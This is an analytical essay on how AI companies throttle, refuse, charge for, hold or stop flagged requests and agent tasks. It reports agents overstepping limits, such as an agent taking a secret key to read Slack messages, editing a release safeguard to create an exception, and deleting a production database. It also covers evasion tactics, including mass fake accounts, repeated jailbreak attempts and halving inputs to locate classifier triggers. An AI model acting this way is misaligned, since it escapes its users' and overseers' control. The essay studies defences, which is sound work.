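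OpenAI asks users affected by a mistake to contact support with the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task. It says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. API customers can ask for their access back before the seven-day suspension ends, but OpenAI doesn't promise a reply by any particular time, so the reply may come too late to help. Google's error message, as users quoted it in *Gemini Code Assist API 403 Error*, gave an email address for appeals, but those users finally regained access when Google restored everyone at once.

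Milder responses need an appeal route as much as cutoffs do. In *Sticky project usage security throttles*, a paying user of Google Flow, an image generator, describes making a burst of rapid requests while trying to get one detail right. Flow flagged "unusual activity" and reduced the user's limit to one image per request. The limit was still in place more than a week later, longer than a seven-day suspension would have lasted, and the help centre hadn't resolved it.

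## Does the harm depend on speed and volume?

The one-image limit that Google Flow put on its customer would badly hamper someone trying to flood the internet with fake pictures, but it would hardly affect someone who wanted a single convincing fake. Slowing mainly prevents harms that take many actions or have to happen quickly, as with worms and password guessing.

Fraud often takes many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per victim. The studio made its money by charging users to send more messages, so a tenfold throttle would probably have cost it most of its income.

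Attacks on computer networks also take many exchanges, and sometimes they depend on speed. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from one stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If AI did all the work, a tenfold throttle would have stretched that to about 30 hours, and somebody at the company might have noticed. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Slowing those agents would give defenders more time between versions.

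Biological weapons are a harder case because the harm depends on the volume of help but hardly at all on its speed. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer slipping through, since it expects that someone making a weapon would need repeated troubleshooting tailored to each step. Throttling would do little to prevent this because laboratory work is already slow. Someone who has waited four days for an experiment to finish can wait another hour for advice. OpenAI relies on refusals and bans instead.

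OpenAI calls this expectation a hypothesis, and it seems weaker for experts than for novices. OpenAI suggested that an expert trying to create a new pathogen might be held back by a lack of creative ideas or novel designs, among other things, and a single answer could contain a good idea.

The exploit that the hospital engineer asked for would also fit in one answer. OpenAI regards an exploit as one step in a process that takes dozens to hundreds of turns, but an attacker who can do the other steps himself needs only the exploit. In July, OpenAI said it was relatively unconcerned about jailbreaks that work on only one task. By September, its threat model for Astra included jailbreaks that unlock an important step in a severe attack.

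Attackers also need fewer tokens when they use better models. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. So a token limit that allowed one successful attack a day with Sol would allow about three with Astra.

### Counting attempts

An attacker who needs only one harmful answer may still need many attempts to get it. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of getting past the safeguards, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then:

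chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and its *n*th power is the chance that all *n* fail. OpenAI scores its models the same way in some jailbreak tests, where a model passes only if it withstands all *n* of the simulated attacker's attempts.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 0.001), an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts in a day has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a throttle allows only 100 attempts, that chance falls to 9.5%. When the chance is this low, it is roughly the number of attempts, *n*, times *p*, so cutting the attempts to a tenth protects about as well as making the safeguards ten times harder to get past.

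The attacker can make up the lost attempts, though. After ten days at the slower rate he has made 1,000 attempts, and his chance is 63% again. With ten accounts, he reaches 1,000 attempts in one day.

Throttling also does little unless *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is already tiny. Without its outside monitors, Astra withstood 98.2% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological threats and 91.5% of a set about cybersecurity. If those rates held for independent attempts, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once within 39 attempts in biology and eight in cybersecurity. A limit of 100 attempts a day would barely slow them. In practice, the monitors should make *p* much lower.

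Attackers learn from each attempt, so real attempts aren't independent. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign, so finding them took many requests but each later success took few. At 100 requests a day per account, the search would have taken four months with one account, or a day with 120 accounts.

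The same formula can work in the defender's favour. If an attack takes 200 turns and a monitor has a 2% chance of catching each one, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one. Slowing down doesn't help the attacker here, since a turn is as likely to be caught next month as today. But the service has to do more than refuse the turn it catches, or the attacker can reword it and carry on.

OpenAI argues that an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns if every turn needs its own jailbreak, but this holds only if failures destroy progress, as a ban might. If each jailbreak works half the time, an attacker who can retry failed turns will finish a 50-turn attack in about 100 attempts. If every failure sends him back to the start, his chance of getting through all 50 turns on each try is about one in a quadrillion. A ban usually destroys only some of his progress, because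 he can often take his notes and code to a new account.

### What copying campaigns show about accounts

Companies that copy models have shown how easily an attacker can replace lost accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their models on its answers without permission. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

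The companies bought access from resellers, who replaced each account that Anthropic banned and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Individual prompts could look harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

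The campaigns then grew. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges.

Dividing the figures in Anthropic's September report by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each one was:

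| Company | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout. Even so, a limit of 100 requests a day would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account, while a programmer using an agent could easily exceed it. Under that limit, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate, not many more than it had reportedly used that spring. The content of Moonshot's requests wouldn't have stood out either, because they came from its own customers, who thought they were using a Moonshot model.

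Bans alone don't solve this. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, but doesn't include how many of their owners came back.

Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to prove their identity. A throttle on the whole group would work better than one on each account, but once Anthropic is confident that the group belongs to a copier, it has little reason to serve those accounts at all.

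Anthropic has also made new accounts less useful to copiers. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that on some recent models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created a piece of Claude's encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can have the model read it again. A copier who loses an account therefore can't simply move the stored reasoning to a new one. A related rule bars editing the conversation that precedes the reasoning. Anthropic first applied it to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts, and extended it to everyone with Fable 5.2.

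### Charging for refused requests

A company can also charge for attempts. Under the June 2026 version of Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal before any output was free and didn't count against the customer's rate limit. An attacker could therefore test as many wordings as they liked, as long as the classifiers caught each one before Fable started writing.

By November, refusals counted against the limit, and the revised version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed three categories of refusals that customers also had to pay for: biology, building frontier AI models and extracting Claude's reasoning. The charge also applies in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the aim is to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

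If each attempt costs *c* and has probability *p* of succeeding, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At one cent an attempt and *p* = 0.001, that is ten dollars. A biologist flagged by mistake twice a day would pay two cents a day. Unlike a rate limit, the charge adds up to the same amount whether the attacker uses one account or a thousand, and waiting doesn't reduce it.

Ten dollars won't deter an AI company. The 12,000 test requests would have cost $120 at a cent each. Many of the fraudulent accounts also use stolen credit cards or access keys, so the victims of the theft pay.

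The charge may also be higher for honest users than for attackers. The customer pays for the text the model was given, since the model hasn't written anything. A biologist who attaches a 300-page report pays far more for a mistaken refusal than an attacker does when testing one-line prompts. If her request then falls back to a weaker model, she pays for that answer too.

Anthropic limits this problem by charging for refusals only in the categories where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, so the hospital engineer would pay nothing for a refusal that came before any output. But an attacker looking for a cybersecurity jailbreak wouldn't pay for those refusals either, and could keep trying up to his rate limit.

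### When slowing is the best choice

A simple model can show when slowing is better than both allowing and blocking. It considers one flagged session and uses five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the session is malicious
- *H* is the harm a malicious session does if the company allows it
- *r* is the share of that harm that remains after slowing
- *d* is what a delay costs an honest user
- *b* is what a block costs an honest user

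Assume for now that a block prevents all the harm. The expected losses are:

| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow | *qH* |
| Slow | *qrH* + (1 − *q*)*d* |
| Block | (1 − *q*)*b* |

The comparison is easier with the odds *o* = *q*/(1 − *q*), the number of malicious flagged sessions for each honest one. Dividing every loss by 1 − *q* gives *oH* for allowing, *orH* + *d* for slowing and *b* for blocking. Slowing beats allowing when *o* is above *d*/((1 − *r*)*H*) and beats blocking when *o* is below (*b* − *d*)/(*rH*).

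Both conditions can hold at the same odds only if *d*/*b* is less than 1 − *r*. This means the share of the harm that slowing prevents must be larger than the burden of a delay as a fraction of the burden of a block. If a delay is a tenth as burdensome to an honest user as a block, slowing must prevent more than a tenth of the harm to ever be the best choice.

*H* doesn't appear in this condition. Greater harm lowers the odds at which the company should start slowing or blocking, but it can't make slowing worthwhile if slowing prevents too little.

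For an invented example, let *H* = 1,000, *b* = 10 and *d* = 1. One session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million sessions, it flags 80 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones, so the odds after a flag are about 0.008. The losses per honest flagged session are:

| Response | Slowing leaves half the harm (*r* = 0.5) | Slowing leaves 95% of the harm (*r* = 0.95) |
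|---|---|---|
| Allow | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | 5 | 8.6 |
| Block | 10 | 10 |

The middle column could describe a spammer who gets half as many messages out when slowed. Slowing is the best choice there, as it would be at any odds between 0.002 and 0.018. The last column is closer to an attacker who needs one answer and will usually wait for it. Slowing is never the best choice in that case, and the best choice changes from allowing to blocking when the odds reach 0.01.

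At odds of 0.008, the company should therefore let the flagged sessions continue. If the classifier improved to wrongly flag 0.5% of honest sessions instead of 1%, the odds would double to 0.016, and the company should block all flagged sessions. With *r* = 0.5, the company should keep slowing them after the same improvement.

The attempts formula can help estimate *r*. The throttle that cut an attacker's chance from 63% to 9.5% left about 15% of the expected harm (*r* ≈ 0.15), which would make slowing very attractive. But if the attacker keeps trying for ten days or opens ten accounts, *r* returns to 1 and slowing achieves nothing. A company that tests a throttle over a single day, on one account at a time, will probably overestimate how much it reduces harm.

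A hold fits the same model, with *r* as the share of harm that the second check misses. Suppose the check catches 80% of malicious flagged sessions, about the share of hard cybersecurity examples that OpenAI's monitor caught, and wrongly blocks 5% of honest ones. Then *r* is 0.2, and the burden on an honest user is 1 for the delay plus an average of 0.5 for mistaken blocks. In the example, the loss is 3.1, lower than for any of the other responses. The result would be the same even for an attacker who needed only one answer.

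### What the model leaves out

Blocking doesn't prevent all the harm, since a blocked attacker can reword his request or open another account. If a share *s* of the harm remains after a block, slowing can be best when *d*/*b* is less than (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*). If half the harm remains, slowing in the example would have to prevent only a twentieth of the harm instead of a tenth. The less harm a block prevents, the stronger the case for slowing, although extra accounts that get around a block will usually get around a throttle too.

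The model also treats each session separately. OpenAI assesses cybersecurity risk across a whole campaign, because a user can combine harmless-looking steps from several sessions, accounts and products. When a user does this, no single session has a meaningful *H*. The dating-app studio's prompts read like ordinary role-play. If the studio had given each persona its own account, each account would have sent about 36 messages a day, as a talkative person might.

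*H* also leaves out what an attacker does elsewhere. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Blocking protected Fable, but it prevented less harm overall than one would estimate from Anthropic's records of Fable alone.

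A company also has to guess how much harm a session would have done, though it can measure how long a delay lasts and how many customers leave after a block. If the guess is ten times too high, every threshold in the example would fall to a tenth of its value, and the advice at odds of 0.008 would change to blocking for either value of *r*.

Finally, every block in the model does the same amount of harm. Refusing an agent's first request may delay an honest user by a few minutes, whereas stopping the agent after it has changed half the settings on a server could do far more harm.

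## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

When a model refuses to answer a question, nothing outside the conversation changes. An agent that has worked for an hour may have rewritten files, paid half the suppliers on a list or taken a website offline for maintenance, and stopping it does not undo any of that. Slowing the agent lets the task continue, along with any damage it is doing.

A company should therefore have stronger evidence before it stops a task than before it refuses one. In the earlier model, blocking became better than allowing when the odds that a session was malicious reached 0.01. That threshold is *b*/*H*, the harm a block does to the user divided by the harm of a malicious session. If stopping a task halfway through raises *b* from 10 to 200, the threshold rises to 0.2, or one malicious session for every five honest ones.

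### Agents that overstep their instructions

Most of the safeguards described so far look for users who mean harm. With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misalignment, which here means an agent doing something its user didn't want. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether the agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it reads or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It is separate from the mid-answer hold, which looks for misuse.

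The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can show why an agent is deleting a folder, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI estimated how often it would overstep. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, had Astra redo the last turn of each, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns, about one in 1,600, for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times on the same tasks.

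In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, a user asked Astra to release emergency changes straight from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed only the main version to be released, so Astra edited the safeguard to make an exception.

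The second user might have been horrified or grateful. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed its instructions, but the user can often tell whether it did, because she knows what she meant. The company can sensibly ask her whether to continue, as it couldn't with a suspected attacker, because she is the person the monitor is meant to protect.

### Checking alongside the agent or ahead of it

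The monitor runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait for it. If an agent acts every four seconds and the monitor takes 20 seconds to detect a problem, the agent will take about five more actions in the meantime. OpenAI hasn't published how quickly the monitor reacts to customers' agents, but it warns in its guide that a harmful action may be complete before the monitor detects it, and that a stopped request "does not undo earlier actions".

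An agent can do serious damage with a single action. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the hosting company, Railway, let one command delete everything without asking for confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the live data.

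Throttling the model would hardly have helped PocketOS, because the agent would have sent the command only a little later and Railway would have carried it out just as fast. A monitor with a 20-second lag would have raised the alarm after the data was deleted. A check had to happen before the command ran, either at Railway or in the software running the agent.

OpenAI's Codex has a check called Auto-review. Before an agent can run certain commands outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works, a second model judges whether they are safe. If it blocks a command, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar.

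OpenAI also gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user first, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. It tested the policy on office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra made far fewer mistakes even without the policy, which only reduced its overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. Perhaps Astra made most of its remaining mistakes by failing to recognise when it should ask.

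### What happens after a flag

When the misalignment monitor finds a serious problem, the outcome depends on which product the agent runs in. The table combines information from the developer guide and OpenAI's help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

| Where the agent runs | What OpenAI does | Can the user resume? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Pauses the conversation and shows its findings | Yes, where the product offers the option |
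| ChatGPT or Codex, in some cases such as on mobile or under an agreement not to retain data | Ends the conversation without a detailed explanation | No |
| Responses API, if the requests carry enough context to link them | Returns an error and blocks the rest of the conversation | No |
| Responses API, if they don't | Sends an alert if the developer has set one up | The agent never stopped |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because this monitor doesn't cover it | The agent never stopped |

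The Responses API is OpenAI's main interface for developers who build agents. Some of these developers' products send each request separately, with nothing linking it to earlier requests in the same task. OpenAI can still check those requests, but it can't find the rest of the conversation and stop it. OpenAI left out the older Chat Completions API because it doesn't let Astra reason and use tools at the same time.

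In ChatGPT or Codex, users can compare the findings with what they wanted and let the agent continue. The monitor stays active and can pause the agent again. If users can't tell whether it is safe to continue, OpenAI advises them to leave the task stopped.

Recovery is harder in the API. The developer's program receives the error code "misalignment_policy_violation", and OpenAI tells developers not to retry the work automatically, but to stop sending out further actions, keep their records, and have a person check what the agent has already changed. Even if the flag was wrong, somebody has to start a new conversation and work out where the old one stopped. This is hard for a small company whose agent was running unattended overnight.

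Developers can also get alerts through a webhook, a message that OpenAI sends to the developer's server. Each alert includes a "request_paused" field. If it is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the guide warns that this doesn't confirm that the agent's work has stopped. OpenAI controls the model but not the computers that run the agent's commands.

### The 30-minute rule inside OpenAI

OpenAI has a different rule for models it is training or testing. It tightened its controls after agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the new procedure.

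Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

Pausing an agent before a problem is confirmed puts the burden of proof on the people who want it to continue. If staff had to confirm the problem first, the agent could keep running for hours while they argued about an unclear case.

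But the activity continues during those 30 minutes, whereas the mid-answer hold pauses the output before checking it. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting the activity, so the two periods could add up to an hour. At one action every four seconds, an agent could take 900 actions in that time. OpenAI therefore also relies on isolating its training systems, so that one break-in shouldn't give a model access to the internet.

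The rule covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Since OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it has required monitoring whenever anyone in the company runs Astra with tools. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks.

Pausing by default makes sense for training because a stop is expensive but seldom destructive. In the model's terms, *b* is moderate and *H* could be enormous, so even weak evidence justifies a pause. OpenAI held back its largest training run that summer and restarted it on 28 August. Stopping a customer's agent, however, can itself do harm, because the agent may be halfway through changing a live system that people depend on.

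### A database migration flagged halfway

Suppose the hospital engineer asks an agent to restructure the table that holds the hospital's 36 million appointment records. The agent uses gh-ost, a tool that GitHub's engineers built for this job. GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016) explains that the tool creates an empty table with the new structure, copies the records across in small batches, and updates the copy as staff change the original. When the two tables match, the tool swaps them. At 5,000 records a second, the copying takes two hours.

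After an hour, the misalignment monitor flags the agent because the new table has no column for doctors' notes. The engineer may have asked the agent to leave it out, or the agent may have wrongly decided that nobody used the notes. The monitor could instead have flagged something worse, such as the agent sending patient records to an outside server while copying them.

gh-ost has controls that correspond to all three responses. An engineer can slow the copying or suspend it completely. She can tell the tool to finish copying but postpone the swap until she gives permission. Severalnines, a database company, describes a third command, "panic", which stops the migration immediately. The outcomes would be roughly these:

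| Response after one hour | The engineer wanted the column gone | The agent dropped it by mistake | The agent is also leaking records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the copying tenfold | She gets the new table nine hours late | The bad table goes live nine hours late, unless somebody checks it | Records leak more slowly |
| Postpone the swap | She approves it, with little delay | She can catch the mistake before anyone uses the new table | Records keep leaking |
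| End the task | She has to start again | The old table stays in use | The leak stops, but the hospital can't recover what has gone |

Postponing the swap is clearly best in the first two cases. Until the swap, the hospital's software uses the old table, so the copying does no harm even if the new table is wrong. The engineer can compare the two tables in the morning. Slowing the copying gives her more time to notice a problem but no warning of one, and it delays a legitimate job by nine hours.

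If the agent is leaking records, however, it should stop at once, even if that ruins the migration, because each leak is irreversible. The right response thus depends on the suspected harm. OpenAI's alerts can include a category of concern, which would help the engineer choose, but for some requests, including those under a no-retention agreement, the alerts may not include a reason.

OpenAI can't issue gh-ost's commands. If OpenAI ends the agent's conversation while gh-ost is running as a separate program on the hospital's server, gh-ost may keep running and would swap the tables an hour later, with no agent or engineer watching. To avoid this, the engineer should postpone the swap from the start, or the software running the agent should suspend gh-ost whenever it receives OpenAI's error.

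### Halting in a safe state

In engineering, a safe state is a condition that a system can stay in without causing harm. A train can usually reach one by braking, but an aircraft over the ocean has to fly on to an airport even if something is wrong. The migration is in a safe state while the swap is on hold, because the hospital can keep using the old table for as long as it needs.

Other ways of restructuring a table are harder to stop. MySQL, the database that gh-ost works with, has its own command for this, but GitHub's engineers warned in 2016 that killing it halfway led either to a long wait while the database undid the work or to corruption of the database's record of its own structure. Older migration tools used triggers, small programs inside the database, to keep the new table up to date. An engineer could pause the copying but not the triggers, since removing them would lose data,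 and on busy servers the triggers alone could bring the database down.

GitHub solved this by choosing a migration method that engineers could pause. Developers of other tools have copied the idea or arrived at it separately. The database system Vitess has an option, described in *ddl_strategy flags*, that delays a migration's final switch until the user asks for it.

An agent often works across several systems at once, which makes it harder to stop safely. Suppose an agent has to pay 40 suppliers and OpenAI stops it after 17. This does little harm if the company has a record of which 17 it paid. Without that record, a replacement agent might pay those 17 again. The company could prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank reject duplicates.

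Some tasks also include a stretch where there is no safe point to stop. If the agent has to take the old appointment system offline before it can start the new one, stopping it between those steps leaves the hospital with no appointment system. Any request for approval should come before that stretch. Once it has begun, the hospital may be better off letting the agent finish, or having ordinary software restore the old system. Asking the suspect agent to undo its own work would give it more time to do damage.

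OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests similar timing in a sample instruction that developers can give their agents. The agent should finish all the preparatory work first, so that the user's approval is the final step before it deploys a change or publishes a website. It doesn't need permission for reversible tasks. In a job with 200 steps, the engineer might then have to approve three. If she had to approve all 200, she would soon stop reading the requests.

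### The stop button in European law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply a high-risk AI system to let the people overseeing it interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". It also asks suppliers to help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely too heavily on an AI's output. That overreliance is also a danger when an engineer has 200 steps to approve.

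According to the legal guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the control has to bring the system to a safe state, not just pause it. A button that killed MySQL's restructuring command halfway would stop the system but might well fail this test. Postponing gh-ost's swap seems closer to what the article requires. Human overseers must also be given the control, so an automatic stop by OpenAI wouldn't be enough. The article's requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how elaborate the control has to be.

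As of December 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act is not yet binding. It was due to apply from 2 August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

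Other parts of the Act already apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell, in August 2025. Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026. None of these rules includes Article 14's stop requirement.

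The hospital's migration agent probably won't fall under Article 14 even in 2027, because the Act doesn't treat restructuring a database as a high-risk use. A system can also qualify as high-risk by being a safety component, but the July amendment makes clear that this excludes software meant only for automation or convenience. An AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be covered. To halt it safely, the hospital would need to keep an up-to-date list of waiting patients so that nurses could take over the ranking by hand.

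## What each response tells honest and hostile users

Honest users and attackers often have to guess why an AI service's answer is late, poor or missing. If the company explains the reason to honest users, it also explains it to attackers.

The table is based on the usual practice of giving users a short notice for a fallback, refusal or suspension. It covers only delays without a notice.

| Response | What an honest user can infer | What a hostile user can infer | What each will probably do next |
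|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Very little, since the server may be busy or the question hard | Little from one delay, more from timing many requests | Both wait, though some honest users give up |
| Fallback | A classifier flagged something, and a weaker model answered | This wording didn't get through | She checks the answer more carefully, and he rewords |
| Hidden degradation | Nothing, so she may take the answer as the model's best | Nothing until he tests the answer | She relies on it, and he compares it with another model's |
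| Refusal | The company won't answer this, often for unclear reasons | This wording didn't get through | She rewords, explains herself or goes elsewhere, and he rewords |
| Suspension | The company suspects her account | The company has found this account | She appeals or leaves, and he opens another account |

The two middle columns are similar because both users see the same screen. The attacker learns more mainly because he is willing to run experiments.

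### What people make of a delay

People often take a slow answer as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people do three writing or advice tasks with an AI assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word, then wrote at the same speed for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The wait had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the answers.

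Many participants didn't notice the wait. About 27% of the 2-second group reported a delay, compared with 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. None of the themes the researchers listed involved a safety check, though nothing in the experiment would have suggested one.

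Slow answers make some users give up, mostly when the wait is very long. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Some answers were slow only because a model's provider was busy, so the researchers could separate the effect of waiting from the difficulty of the question. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%. The share hardly changed up to a typical wait of 40 seconds, but it was 3.6 points lower in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds.

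A company should therefore lose few conversations to a safety check that takes a few seconds. Holding back an answer until it is complete, however, may make users judge it more harshly. When a model on compar:IA had already answered the same opening question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored one all at once. For 265 stored texts that visitors saw both ways, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

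Under OpenAI's stricter hold, users see nothing until the complete answer has passed a check. If a product then displays it all at once, users may think less of the answer. The comparison with compar:IA isn't exact, because the stored answers there appeared almost instantly, while these would appear after a wait. A developer could reveal the checked text gradually, but users would then wait even longer for the end of the answer.

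An attacker can learn more from delays by timing many requests. If most of his wordings get an immediate answer and a few take five seconds longer, the slow ones probably triggered the classifier, even if the second check let them through. Ordinary congestion also causes delays, so he might have to send each wording several times to tell the difference. OpenAI's on-screen notice about extra checks makes this repetition unnecessary.

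### Where the network analogy fails

A TCP sender slows down after a lost or marked packet, even if a weak wireless signal caused the loss. A person has no such rule for how to respond when a chatbot is slow.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* found it about three times slower than the previous model and hoped this was "just a launch day issue", which it may have been. Another user, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), noticed one afternoon that the tool had become much slower and felt different. Only the second user learned the cause, by reading Codex's logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. OpenAI, as quoted in the forum thread, planned to add notices to every version of Codex telling users when it rerouted them.

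Even if users understood a delay perfectly, it would be the wrong signal. On a crowded network, every sender should send less. But an AI company wants the engineer to carry on, perhaps after explaining her job, and the attacker to give up. Slowing both of them down doesn't signal to either what the company wants them to do.

Error codes such as OpenAI's "cyber_policy" are closer to the network's marks because a program can act on them. But the signal has to reach whoever needs it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators who tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

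### How people react to a refusal

Wester and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), found that users often considered brief refusals more frustrating, less useful and less relevant than responses that explained the problem or suggested something else.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five responses to the same questions: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to another topic, partial compliance and a full answer. Partial compliance meant giving general information that nobody could act on, without phrases such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". The study had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of questions and responses. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and people's reasons for asking made hardly any difference.

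People preferred a refusal that didn't look like one, which is slightly awkward for anyone who favours openness. But partial compliance, unlike hidden degradation, lets users see that something was withheld. If the engineer asks for a test program and gets a general account of how testers confirm a fix, she can see that there is no program, whereas she can't see what is missing from a program that someone has quietly made worse. The study measured how people felt about a response, which is a poor guide to whether it misled them.

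An explanation may also change later behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where moderators often remove a post without telling its writer why. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators choose when to explain, and may do it more for people who seem willing to learn, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. The result also concerns people who broke a rule they could learn to follow, and the engineer hasn't broken one.

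A refusal is useful to an attacker because it shows whether a request triggered the classifier. Suppose a request includes ten files, and one of them triggers it. A user can remove half the files, try again, and keep halving whichever group contains the problem file until he finds it, which takes at most four tries. The engineer could use this method to discover that an old exploit in her project folder was causing the refusals, and an attacker could use it to find the phrase that exposes him. Charging for refusals adds little to the expense of such a short search.

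Hidden degradation takes that yes or no away from both of them.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page safety report, or system card. According to the report, Fable would give less effective help with requests about frontier AI development, such as building systems to train a model across many machines or designing AI chips, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage the next day.

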